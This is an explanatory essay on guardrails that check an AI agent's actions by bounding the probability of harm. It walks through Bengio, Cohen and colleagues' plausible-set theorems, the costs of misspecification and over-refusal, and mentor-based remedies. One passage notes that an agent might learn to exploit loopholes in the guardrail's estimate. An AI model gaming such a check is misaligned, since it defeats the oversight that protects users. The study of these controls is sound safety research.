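# Conservative upper bounds on harm probability versus accurate harm prediction

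## Two ways to judge whether an action is too dangerous

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money on a user's behalf. Some of these actions can do damage. One way to limit the damage is to check each action before it runs and refuse those that are too risky. The check can use a prediction, which should be as close as possible to the true probability of harm, or an upper bound, which only has to be no lower than that probability. A bound that is far too high still protects people, so some AI safety researchers hope that bounding harm is easier than predicting it. Whether they are right depends a lot on what "easier" means and on how many harmless actions the bound blocks.

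Checks that rely on prediction already exist. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes one that forecasts how the agent's situation will change after a proposed action. The check scores both the hazard of that step and the risk accumulated so far in the run, then allows, holds or blocks the action. *SafePred* (2026) describes another, for agents that operate a computer, in which a language model forecasts an action's consequences. Bounds are less developed, and most of what researchers know about them comes from theorems and toy experiments.

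### Harm, thresholds and two kinds of error

Suppose an agent tidying a programmer's laptop proposes a command that deletes an old folder. The possible harm is that the programmer loses work that has no other copy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) represents harm as a variable $H$ that equals 1 if a harmful event occurs and 0 if it does not. The paper leaves open which event that is. Because $H$ doesn't measure severity, anyone who cares about severity has to build it into the choice of event, such as losing a day's work or losing a year's. The *harm probability* of an action is the probability that taking it in a given context leads to $H = 1$. The context matters because the same command is harmless on a laptop with a fresh backup.

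A *guardrail* is a check that refuses an action when its estimated or bounded harm probability exceeds a threshold $C$. If $C$ is 1%, the true harm probability of deleting the folder is 3%, and the guardrail's figure is 0.2%, the guardrail wrongly allows the deletion. If the true probability is 0.2% and the figure is 3%, the guardrail refuses an acceptable action, which is *overcaution*. An accurate predictor has to avoid both mistakes, while a *sound bound* has to avoid only the first. A sound bound is never below the true harm probability, or is below it only with a small probability that its author states in advance.

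*SafePred* reports that in its tests, smaller open models without extra training often classed reasonable exploration by the agent as high risk. This is an error if the model is meant to predict harm accurately, but it is acceptable if the model only has to give an upper bound on the probability of harm. In that case, the only downside is that the agent gets less done for the user.

A sound bound is *tight* if it lies close to the true value and *vacuous* if it is so high that it excludes nothing. How tight a bound needs to be depends on where the true probability lies relative to the threshold. If deleting the folder has a true harm probability of 0.001%, a bound of 0.5% is 500 times the true value but still allows the action, because it is under the 1% threshold. If the true probability is 0.8%, a bound only 1.5 times the true value blocks the action. So a loose bound might work well for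 an agent whose ordinary actions nearly all have harm probabilities far below the threshold, and badly for one that works close to it.

### The committee

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use an imagined committee of wise people to explain how someone could promise to stay above the true harm probability without knowing it. Each member has a theory about how the world works, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Each member states a probability that the proposed action will cause harm.

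In a hypothetical committee of ten, nine members put the risk of deleting the folder at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 5%. The equally weighted average is 0.59%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows the deletion. That is fine if one of the nine is right, but if the tenth is right, the committee has outvoted its only correct member and the agent takes five times the permitted risk. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate instead of the average blocks the deletion. As long as one of the ten is right, the true risk cannot exceed 5%, and this bound holds even if nobody knows which member is right.

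If each member has a one-in-ten chance of being correct, however, the average of 0.59% is the right probability of harm given everything the committee knows. Over many such decisions, harm would follow at about that rate, though the average guarantees nothing about this particular laptop. Someone who fully trusts the weights has no obvious reason to prefer the tenth member's figure to the average. The case for the highest figure is strongest when people doubt the weights, or when one mistake would be so bad that a low rate of harm over many decisions would not make up for it.

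Real theories do not all fit the data equally well, and the full version of the argument uses Bayes' rule to weigh them. A *theory* $\tau$ is a complete probabilistic hypothesis about how observations and harm come about. The *prior* $P(\tau)$ is the weight it has before any data. After data $D$, it has a new weight, the *posterior*, which grows with how probable the theory made the data:

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')}$$

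The committee's vote then becomes the *posterior average* (papers usually call it the posterior predictive), which is the harm probability averaged over theories with these weights. With $x$ for the action and its context:

$$P(H=1 \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

The most worried member's figure becomes a maximum over a *plausible set*, the theories with enough posterior weight to be worth consulting:

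$$\max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

The average and the maximum respond differently to new evidence. If new data cut the tenth member's weight from 10% to 2%, the average drops to about 0.2%. The maximum stays at 5% until that member is removed, when it drops straight to 0.1%.

The upper bound is the highest harm probability that any included theory gives, so it depends on which theories are included. A strict rule may exclude the correct theory, and the bound can then fall below the true probability of harm. A lax rule lets in many theories that predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues prove theorems about where the threshold for inclusion can be set. Their guarantees also rest on *realizability*, the assumption that the true theory is among those under consideration and has prior weight above zero. If it isn't among them, even the highest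 estimate from the other theories may be too low.

### A bound that is always right and permits nothing

An upper bound of 1 on the probability of harm is sound for every action in every context, and it requires no data, computation or domain knowledge. A guardrail that uses this bound with any threshold below 1 refuses every action.

An upper bound of 1 on the probability of harm is always sound, whereas no single prediction is accurate for both deleting a junk folder and deleting a thesis. This makes a sound bound easier to find than an accurate prediction, but a bound of 1 is useless because it would rule out every action. The practical question is whether it is still easier to find a sound bound when the bound must also be low enough to allow a decent share of the actions that are in fact acceptable.

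Even mathematically sophisticated methods can do no better than the trivial upper bound of 1 on the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that one of their own bounds divides by a quantity that may be very small, so the result can be much larger than 1. Taking the maximum over a set of plausible theories can also fail. If the set includes every conceivable theory, one of them will always assign probability 1 to harm from the next action, so the maximum is 1 again. The first open question listed at the end of their paper is whether one can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it.

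### Where the proposal came from

In a February 2024 essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that a highly capable AI must not make confidently wrong predictions about harm, especially catastrophic harm. He thinks ordinary training encourages such predictions because it tends to settle on one explanation of the data when many others fit just as well. He proposes an AI that keeps track of all the plausible explanations and rejects an action if any of them predicts major harm. The explanations could be computer programs, with a prior that favours short ones, for instance by halving with each extra bit of length.

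Computing such a posterior exactly is infeasible, so Bengio wants to train neural networks to approximate it. He ranks their possible errors by how much they matter for safety. A network may get the weights slightly wrong, which further training can repair. It may treat a bad hypothesis as plausible, which he finds not too worrying because the result is an unnecessary refusal. Or it may miss a plausible hypothesis altogether, which he calls the really serious danger because the missing hypothesis may be the one that predicts the harm. This error is also hard to detect, because sampling from the network does not turn up hypotheses to which it gives almost no probability.

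In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, presented a general framework called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The committee fits this framework fairly directly. The weighted theories are the world model, the event $H$ is the specification, and the verifier checks that the bound on harm is below the acceptable level.

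The framework's defenders rely heavily on the difference between a correct claim and an exact one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the framework's co-authors, gives the example of a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50. That claim can be correct without specifying the actual temperature, and it is enough if safety requires only that the temperature stay below 50. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, such a model is called sound (everything it implies is true) but not complete (some truths do not follow from it). A commenter under the post, who had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, called the claim that sound and non-vacuous approximations are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration. The objection is to "non-vacuous", since a model that rules nothing out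 is trivially sound.

The theorems appeared later in 2024, in the paper with the committee, which Bengio and colleagues published in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. By then Bengio had founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing what he calls Scientist AI, partly to serve as a guardrail on agents. Canada and Germany have since committed 300 million Canadian dollars to it, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero's main theoretical paper so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), relies more on approximating the posterior well than on searching for the most pessimistic theory. This suggests that even the people who proposed the bound have not settled whether to bound the probability of harm or predict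 it.

### Easier in what sense

A bound might be easier to obtain than an accurate prediction because it needs less data, less computation or less knowledge of how the world works. People in this debate do not always say which they mean, and a method that needs less of one can need a lot of another.

The first difference is in how much data each approach needs. A predictor needs enough observations to tell the rival theories apart, because until then its estimate is a compromise between them. The highest estimate from any theory under consideration can be at or above the true probability of harm even while the theories still disagree, and more data mostly rule out theories and lower that estimate. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a summary of the 2024 paper, Bengio makes what sounds like a stronger claim, that the approach does not require unlimited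 data, "only" unlimited computation. But unlimited computation gives the exact posterior only for the data available. If there are few data, that posterior is still spread over many theories and the bound is still loose.

The committee method looks harder to compute than prediction. A modest random sample of theories is enough to estimate an average over them, but not to estimate the maximum safely, because the sample may miss a rare theory that gives the highest figure. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the plausible set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone. Finding one alarming theory is enough to refuse an action, but permitting it requires some assurance that no such theory exists.

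In other cases, the exact answer is the hard part. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is safe exactly when the first program runs forever, and no general procedure can determine whether a program will. A guardrail can avoid this problem by refusing every agent with this structure, but it will also refuse the safe ones, whose first program never finishes.

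The two methods differ most in the knowledge they require. To predict whether deleting the folder will lose work, an agent has to know what is in the folder and whether copies exist elsewhere. These are *intermediate variables*, facts about the world through which an action leads to harm. An agent can sometimes find a useful upper bound without knowing one of them. If a backup of the whole disk ran successfully an hour ago and the folder has not changed since, the risk of permanent loss is no higher than the risk that the backup fails, whatever the folder contains. But the agent still has to know about the backup. If it knows about neither the contents nor the backup, it can say little more than that the probability of harm is at most 1.

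## Theorems that bound harm by the most pessimistic plausible theory

The highest harm probability given by any theory in a set is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true harm probability only if the set includes the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove two groups of theorems about how to keep the true theory in the set. One group assumes i.i.d. data, meaning observations drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. The other allows any kind of data, including data influenced by an agent's own choices. Both assume a countable collection of theories (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) in which the true theory, $\tau^*$, has a prior weight above zero. In the formulas below, $h(\tau)$ is the probability of harm from the action under review according to theory $\tau$.

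### Independent data from an unchanging source

Suppose a laptop keeps a log of whether each night's backup worked. The true theory puts the chance of failure at 2% a night, and a rival puts it at 1%. Each successful backup slightly favours the rival, but each failure doubles the odds in favour of the truth, and in the long run the failures count for more. The average gain per observation, in the logarithm of the odds, is the *relative entropy* between the two:

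$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_z P(z \mid \tau^*)\,\log\frac{P(z \mid \tau^*)}{P(z \mid \tau)}$$

This is zero when both theories give every observation $z$ the same probability, and positive otherwise. For the backup log it is about 0.0039 with natural logarithms. If the prior odds favour the rival by 1,000 to 1, the true theory takes about 1,800 nights on average to become as probable as the rival.

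Proposition 3.1 extends this to all the rivals at once. With probability 1, the posterior weight of $\tau^*$ tends to 1, so from some $N$th observation onwards $\tau^*$ has more weight than any other theory. The proof relies on a 1949 theorem by J. L. Doob, which guarantees this convergence for every truth except perhaps a set with total prior weight zero. Since $\tau^*$ has positive prior weight, it can't be in that set.

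The theorem doesn't give the size of $N$, which depends on how closely the best rival theories match the true one and on chance variation in the data. So nobody can tell from the log whether $N$ has passed.

The harm bound for i.i.d. data, Proposition 3.3, works as follows. For each theory, multiply its posterior weight by the harm probability it gives, and call the theory with the largest product $\tilde\tau$. From the $N$th observation onwards, $h(\tilde\tau)$ is at least as high as the true harm probability $h(\tau^*)$. The proof takes one line:

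$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The first inequality holds because $\tau^*$ now has the most weight, and the second because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing both ends by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives the result.

The theorem guarantees a sound bound only after $N$ observations, when the theory with the most weight is the true one. Anyone who knew that $N$ had passed could get the exact harm probability from that theory and would not need a bound.

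In practice the bound can become valid much earlier. By the same algebra, it fails only if some theory with a lower harm probability outweighs the true theory by at least the ratio of their harm probabilities. If the risk is 90% under the true theory and 0.1% under a rival, the rival must have at least 900 times the true theory's weight to cause an underestimate. If the risks are 2% and 1%, twice the weight is enough. In the backup example, with the failure itself as the harm, the bound would become valid only about 180 nights before the true theory became the most probable. So the bound requires far less data than picking the most probable theory when the risk is much higher under the true theory than under its rivals, but only slightly less when the risk is a little higher.

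### Data that the agent's own actions influence

An agent's observations are rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it observes later. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a theory, in the general case, as a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations. The posterior may not converge to the true theory, because a rival theory's predictions may differ early on and then be identical forever. But the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its initial probability.

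To prove this, let $D_t$ be the first $t$ observations and let $W_t = 1/P(\tau^* \mid D_t)$, which grows when the truth loses weight. When observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives

$$W_{t+1} = W_t \cdot \frac{\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D_t)\,P(z \mid \tau, D_t)}{P(z \mid \tau^*, D_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability of $z$ averaged over all the theories, and the denominator is its true probability. The expected value of $W_{t+1}$ is the sum of its values for each $z$, weighted by the true probability of that $z$. The denominator cancels, leaving $W_t$ times a sum of probabilities that cannot exceed 1. So $W$ never rises in expectation, which makes it a *supermartingale*. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding.

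Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how high such a quantity can climb. If it is never negative and starts at $W_0$, the probability that it ever reaches a level $\lambda$ is at most $W_0/\lambda$. Here $W_0 = 1/P(\tau^*)$. Choosing $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(\tau^*))$ makes the probability at most $\delta$, which gives Proposition 4.2. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

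$$P(\tau^* \mid D_t) \;\ge\; \delta\,P(\tau^*) \quad \text{for all } t$$

$\delta$ is the chance of failure that the user of the guardrail is willing to accept. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.01, there is at most a 1% chance that misleading evidence will ever push that theory's weight below 0.001.

In general, no higher floor on the true theory's weight is possible. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories that differ only in the probability they assign to the first observation, which is 1 under the rival theory and $\delta$ under the true one. If that observation occurs and the true theory had a small prior, the true theory's weight drops to about $\delta$ times that prior. Both theories make the same predictions afterwards, so no later evidence restores the lost weight.

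A first harm bound follows quickly. The true harm probability equals the truth's product (weight times harm probability) divided by its weight. Replacing that product with the largest product of any theory can only increase the result, and so can replacing the weight with its floor:

$$h(\tau^*) = \frac{P(\tau^* \mid D_t)\,h(\tau^*)}{P(\tau^* \mid D_t)} \;\le\; \frac{\max_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D_t)\,h(\tau)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}$$

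Proposition 4.3, which the paper calls the weak harm probability bound, is the bound that can be far above 1.

### The plausible set

The stronger bound drops the division and instead uses the floor to decide which theories to consult. Rank the theories from the highest posterior weight to the lowest, and let $\tau_{(n)}$ be the $n$th in the ranking. It belongs to the plausible set if

$$P(\tau_{(n)} \mid D_t) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_{(m)} \mid D_t)$$

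A theory qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. When $\alpha$ is 1, only the top theory qualifies. With a smaller $\alpha$, more theories qualify, but always a finite number, because each additional one multiplies the total weight so far by at least $1/(1-\alpha)$ and that total cannot exceed 1.

Since the running total is never more than 1, any theory whose weight is at least $\alpha$ is in the set. By Proposition 4.2, the truth's weight stays at or above $\delta P(\tau^*)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. So if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta P(\tau^*)$, the truth stays in the set with at least that probability (Proposition 4.4), and the highest harm probability in the set cannot be lower than the true one (Proposition 4.5):

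$$h(\tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} h(\tau) \quad \text{for all times and contexts}$$

The guarantee covers all times and contexts together. With $\delta$ at 1%, a guardrail that checks a million commands has at most a 1% chance of ever using a bound below the true harm probability, instead of a 1% chance on each command. The guarantee also holds from the first observation, rather than only after some unknown $N$. This is the clearest sense in which the paper makes bounding harm easier than predicting it.

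### An invented example with three theories

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder and has three theories about whether a copy exists. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current copy exists | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Only an old copy exists | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| No copy exists | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

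The posterior average is the sum of the products, 0.0507, or about 5%. Almost all of it comes from the theory that no copy exists.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the old-copy theory enters the plausible set because its weight of 0.25 exceeds the required 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The no-copy theory is excluded because its weight of 0.05 is below the required 0.1. The highest harm probability in the set is then 0.02, which is lower than the average. With a 3% threshold, a guardrail using the average would block the deletion, but one using the maximum, which is meant to be pessimistic, would allow it. This can happen because the average gives some weight to every theory, while the maximum ignores theories outside the set. In the paper's simulations, guardrails with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions.

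With $\alpha = 0.04$, the no-copy theory enters the set and the bound rises to 0.9. The i.i.d. rule also gives 0.9, because the no-copy theory has the largest product.

Neither value of $\alpha$ gives a strong guarantee. Suppose the true theory had a prior weight of 0.1. For a 1% chance of failure, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. At $\alpha = 0.04$ the theorem gives less than 60% confidence, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ it gives none. With $\alpha$ below 0.001, all three theories are in the set, so the guaranteed bound is 0.9. The weak bound is 0.045 / 0.001 = 45, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

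If a current copy exists, 0.9 is 900 times too high. To remove the no-copy theory, the agent would need evidence that is roughly 50 times as likely with a copy as without one. Checking the backup disk might provide that evidence.

### How the prior sets alpha

Choosing $\alpha$ requires knowing $P(\tau^*)$, the prior weight of the true theory. Nobody knows which theory is true, so in practice people have to assume a minimum for this weight. The right minimum depends on how many theories the prior covers and how evenly it spreads its weight.

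The prior in Bengio's essay halves with each extra bit of a theory's length. A true theory of 100 bits has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, so limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires an $\alpha$ below about $8 \times 10^{-33}$. A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of text. Any theory that describes a laptop and its owner in useful detail would be far longer and would require a far smaller $\alpha$.

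Such a small $\alpha$ admits strange theories. One example is the true theory with an added exception, that the next command will destroy every file on the laptop. It fits all past data exactly as well as the true theory does, so evidence never changes the ratio between their weights. If the exception takes 50 bits to write down, the ratio stays at $2^{-50}$. That is far more than $\alpha$, so once the true theory has most of the posterior, the exception theory is in the plausible set and the bound is close to 1. If the same construction works for every command, the guardrail refuses them all. A longer true theory makes this worse, because the smaller $\alpha$ admits longer exceptions.

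In his summary of the paper, Bengio says the results assume "a sufficiently broad prior". A broader prior is more likely to include the true theory, but it gives each theory less weight, which requires a smaller $\alpha$. A prior spread evenly over 200 hand-written theories would allow an $\alpha$ of almost 0.00005 at the same 1% chance of failure. That might be workable, but it is hard to believe that one of the 200 theories is exactly right.

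The bound's advantage over the posterior average is that it depends less on a well-chosen prior. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) says that Bayesian conclusions are reliable over repeated use only if the prior is correct. When the true parameters are fixed instead of drawn at random from the prior, there are always false hypotheses that often receive high posterior probability. Proposition 4.2 avoids this problem because its proof treats the truth as fixed and requires only that the prior give it positive weight. A badly chosen prior can make the posterior average too low for a long time, but the maximum over the plausible set remains sound if $\alpha$ is small enough for the prior weight on the truth.

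### Countable, distinct and exactly weighed

The theories have to be countable because the proofs need the true theory to have positive prior weight. If a theory can set the backup failure rate to any real number between 0 and 1, and the prior spreads smoothly over that range, each exact rate has a prior weight of zero and no positive $\alpha$ is small enough. Rounding every rate to three decimal places solves this, though the true rate will probably lie between two of the rounded values. Computer programs are countable, which is one reason to use them as theories. Bengio and colleagues also cite results for uncountable collections in which the posterior concentrates near the truth. A harm bound based on those results would require nearby theories to give similar harm probabilities.

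The i.i.d. theorem also requires any two theories to make different predictions about the observations. Suppose two theories predict identical backup logs but differ on what is in the folder. The true theory has a weight of 0.3 and gives a harm probability of 2%, while the false one has a weight of 0.7 and gives 1%. Their products are 0.006 and 0.007, so the rule picks the false theory and reports 1%, half the true risk. More logs will not correct this, because both theories predict the same logs. The plausible-set theorem has no such requirement and, with a small enough $\alpha$, takes both theories into account. This matters for safety because theories can easily make the same predictions about everything an agent has done so far and different predictions about an action it has never tried.

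Every theory must also be able to give a harm probability. In one illustration in the paper, each theory predicts the next state of the world, and a separate rule gives the probability that a state is harmful:

$$h(\tau) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid x, \tau)\,P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid s')$$

Here $x$ is the current state and proposed action, and $s'$ is the next state. The data don't have to include any examples of harm. The authors suggest that a language model could supply the rule, "perhaps unreliably". But if all the theories share a rule that doesn't count the loss of an only copy as harm, their estimates are all too low, and so is the maximum. Bengio and colleagues address this by letting the theories also differ in their interpretation of "harm", so that the posterior reflects the ambiguity. At least one theory then needs to have the right interpretation, including for unrecorded harm.

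Finally, the theorems use the exact posterior, whereas any real system would estimate it with a neural network. If the network never understates the true theory's weight by more than a factor of 10, making $\alpha$ ten times smaller restores the guarantee, but no $\alpha$ helps if the network gives the true theory zero weight. Bengio and colleagues list correcting such errors as an open problem, and they also worry that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit loopholes in the estimate.

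### When no theory is true

Realizability is the hardest assumption to defend, since no theory a computer can work with will describe the whole world correctly. Statisticians call a collection of theories *misspecified* when the truth is not in it. Bengio and colleagues remark that, for i.i.d. data, their convergence result still holds if $\tau^*$ is replaced by the theories closest to it in relative entropy. The posterior then concentrates on those theories. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) traces this behaviour to work by Berk in 1966 and notes that collecting more data generally does not correct the error.

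The harm bound also carries over, but it then bounds the harm probability under the closest theory, and the real probability may be higher. Closeness here is measured by relative entropy, which depends on how well a theory predicts all the observations on average, and rare disasters contribute little to that average.

For example, suppose an agent records two independent facts about each command, whether it finishes within a second and whether it destroys the only copy of something. The true probabilities are 50% and 1%. One theory is right about speed and gives 50% and 0.1%. Another is right about losses and gives 70% and 1%. The relative entropy from the truth is about 0.014 for the speed theory and 0.087 for the loss theory, so the posterior favours the speed theory even though its probability of harm is ten times too low. If both start with equal weight and $\alpha$ is just under 0.005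 (the limit for a 1% chance of failure if one of them were true), the loss theory drops out of the plausible set after about 70 commands on average. The additional data therefore lower the bound from 1%, which was correct, to 0.1%, which is below the true probability of harm.

The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. Both theories are equally far from the truth, so the log-odds between them follow a random walk, and each theory's posterior weight gets close to 1 infinitely often.

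Michael Cohen, one of the paper's authors, had already faced this objection over an earlier algorithm, in which an AI imitates a person when its top-ranked theories agree and otherwise asks for help. abramdemski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, argued that the world is too complex for any realistic theory to predict everything correctly. Different theories will be accurate about different things, and a good one may lose its high ranking because events happen to test it where it is weak. Cohen replied that over a finite period some realistic theory will be the best at the end, and that its weight will never have become vanishingly small before then, so a suitable $\alpha$ would have kept it. He also thought that an intelligent system would generate new theories that combine the strengths of the old ones.

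Cohen's first reply deals with theories that take turns in the lead, but it doesn't help with the speed and loss theories, because the speed theory is the better predictor at the end and is still wrong about harm. His second reply would help, since a theory with the right speed and the right loss rate would quickly win. But this reply depends on the system detecting that the speed theory is wrong about losses, which is difficult when losses are rare.

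### Repairs for a missing truth

Statisticians have several remedies for misspecification, though they designed none of them for guardrails. One common remedy, which Jewson reviews, raises each theory's likelihood to a power $w$ below 1, so the posterior changes more slowly and stays more spread out. In the example above, setting $w$ to one half would keep the loss theory in the plausible set for about 140 commands instead of 70, but the posterior would still eventually concentrate on the speed theory. A more promising option is to replace the likelihood with a score for how well each theory predicts the quantity that matters, such as losses. The posterior would then favor the loss theory, provided the agent had recorded enough losses to compare the two.

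*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) describes standard posteriors as blind to misspecification and proposes an alternative that stays spread over several parameter values when no single value predicts the data well. Applied to theories of harm, this might stop the plausible set from shrinking to one wrong theory. However, the method aims to predict the observations well, which does not guarantee that it will avoid underestimating the probability of a rare event.

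The closest match to the harm bound comes from research on financial risk. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, build a set of models from the posterior and evaluate a decision by the worst of them. To allow for misspecification, they also include every distribution within relative entropy $\varepsilon$ of a model in the set. If $\varepsilon$ is at least the gap between the truth and the closest model, the worst-case value is at least the true value in the limit of many i.i.d. observations.

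In the example, the speed theory's gap is about 0.014, and the worst distribution within that distance has a loss rate of 1%, which is exactly the true rate. The match is lucky because the theory's only error is about losses. The loss theory already has the right loss rate, but its gap is 0.087. Allowing for that gap raises its figure from 1% to more than 7%, because $\varepsilon$ doesn't indicate which prediction is wrong.

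A guardrail also needs a bound for one particular action, which makes the repair much harder. A gap of 0.014 averaged over all observations could come entirely from an action that makes up one in a thousand of them. The gap for that action alone would be 14, more than large enough for an action with a predicted risk of 0.1% to be certain to cause disaster. The average gap gives no information about an action the agent has never taken. The user also has to choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing the real gap, just as the user of the plausible set has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the prior weight of the truth.

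The bound can hold under a weaker condition than realizability. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that a system learning by trial within safety limits remains safe even if the true dynamics are outside its set of models, as long as the worst outcome the models predict is at least as bad as the real one. The equivalent condition for a guardrail is that, for each action, some theory in the plausible set gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one. This theory can be wrong about everything else, but it has to predict the observations well enough to stay in the set. A copy of the best predictor with its harm probability changed to 1 for every action would meet the condition. The bound would then be sound but would block everything, so the condition is useful only with moderately pessimistic theories.

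In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues make their safety claim relative to the posterior and leave open whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. The 2024 paper suggests another way to relax realizability, by deriving bounds from partial theories, much as people consider what could go wrong before they take a risk. For example, someone can recognise that a backup disk may be full without having a model of the whole laptop. The paper has no theorem for partial theories, and it isn't obvious how Bayes' rule would weigh them, because a theory about a full disk doesn't specify a probability for most of the data.

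## Theorems on what pessimism costs and how a mentor limits it

The plausible-set theorem limits how often a guardrail underestimates harm, but no matching theorem limits how far it overestimates harm. More data may not help, because a theory that copies the true one but adds an exception that predicts harm can fit any amount of data. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might solve this problem.

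### Refusals produce no evidence

Suppose an agent has never run a cleanup command. The true theory gives the command a 0.1% chance of losing work. An alarming theory gives it a 90% chance and agrees with the true theory about every other command. The alarming theory has a posterior weight of 0.5%, and $\alpha$ is 0.1%, so it is in the plausible set. The bound is therefore 90%, and a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the command.

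The agent then runs 10,000 other commands. Both theories predict the results equally well, so their weights stay the same and the guardrail still blocks the cleanup, which is the only command that could distinguish the theories. The posterior average is about 0.55%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the cleanup and update the weights based on the result.

Now a mentor who has checked what the command deletes runs it once, and no work is lost. The true theory gave this outcome a probability of 99.9%, and the alarming theory gave it 10%. The alarming theory's new weight is

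$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.1}{0.005 \times 0.1 + 0.995 \times 0.999} \approx 0.0005$$

This is below $\alpha$, so the theory leaves the plausible set. The bound drops from 90% to 0.1%, and the guardrail allows the command from then on.

Mildly pessimistic theories are harder to remove. If the alarming theory gave a 5% chance of loss instead of 90%, the mentor would need 33 successful runs to rule it out. The mentor also takes on the risk, because if the alarming theory had been right, the demonstration would probably have destroyed the work. The method therefore depends on the mentor knowing something the agent doesn't.

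### An agent that plans for the worst plausible theory

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove theorems about how a mentor can help a cautious agent. Their agent is a reinforcement learner, meaning it receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as possible. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *value* $V$ is the reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less.

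The agent takes the most probable theories, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior. It then follows the policy with the best worst case over this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi}_{\tau}$$

A higher $\beta$ brings in more theories and makes the agent more pessimistic. There is no separate variable for harm. A catastrophe matters to the agent because some theory in the set predicts very low reward after it.

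A pessimistic agent rarely experiments, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the next action. To decide when, it draws one theory at random from its posterior, and one guess about the mentor's policy from a second posterior. If the value of that policy under that theory exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses. For example, if the mentor's sampled value is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 15%. It also defers whenever no policy has a worst-case value above zero.

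Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Roughly, if the mentor's policy kept looking better, the agent would keep deferring, and the demonstrations would teach it enough to do as well by itself. But both values are measured from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already lost someone's thesis, the mentor's value is also calculated with the thesis gone.

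Their safety theorem is about any event $E$ that has never happened. Let $\tau_E$ be the true theory with an added exception, that reward is zero forever once $E$ happens. Until then, the ratio of its weight to the truth's, $c_E$, stays fixed. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\tau_E$ stays in the set, and any policy that is about to cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks a different action or, if every policy has a worst case of zero, defers. The probability that the agent itself ever causes the first occurrence of $E$ is at most

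$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,P(\tau^*)}$$

This agent is safe because of the same kind of false theory that blocked the cleanup command. If $E$ is harmless and useful, the mentor can do it, and the rewards that follow refute $\tau_E$. But if the mentor never does $E$, the agent can avoid it forever, even if it is harmless and useful, and still match the mentor. So the theorems limit overcaution relative to the mentor, but not relative to what is actually safe.

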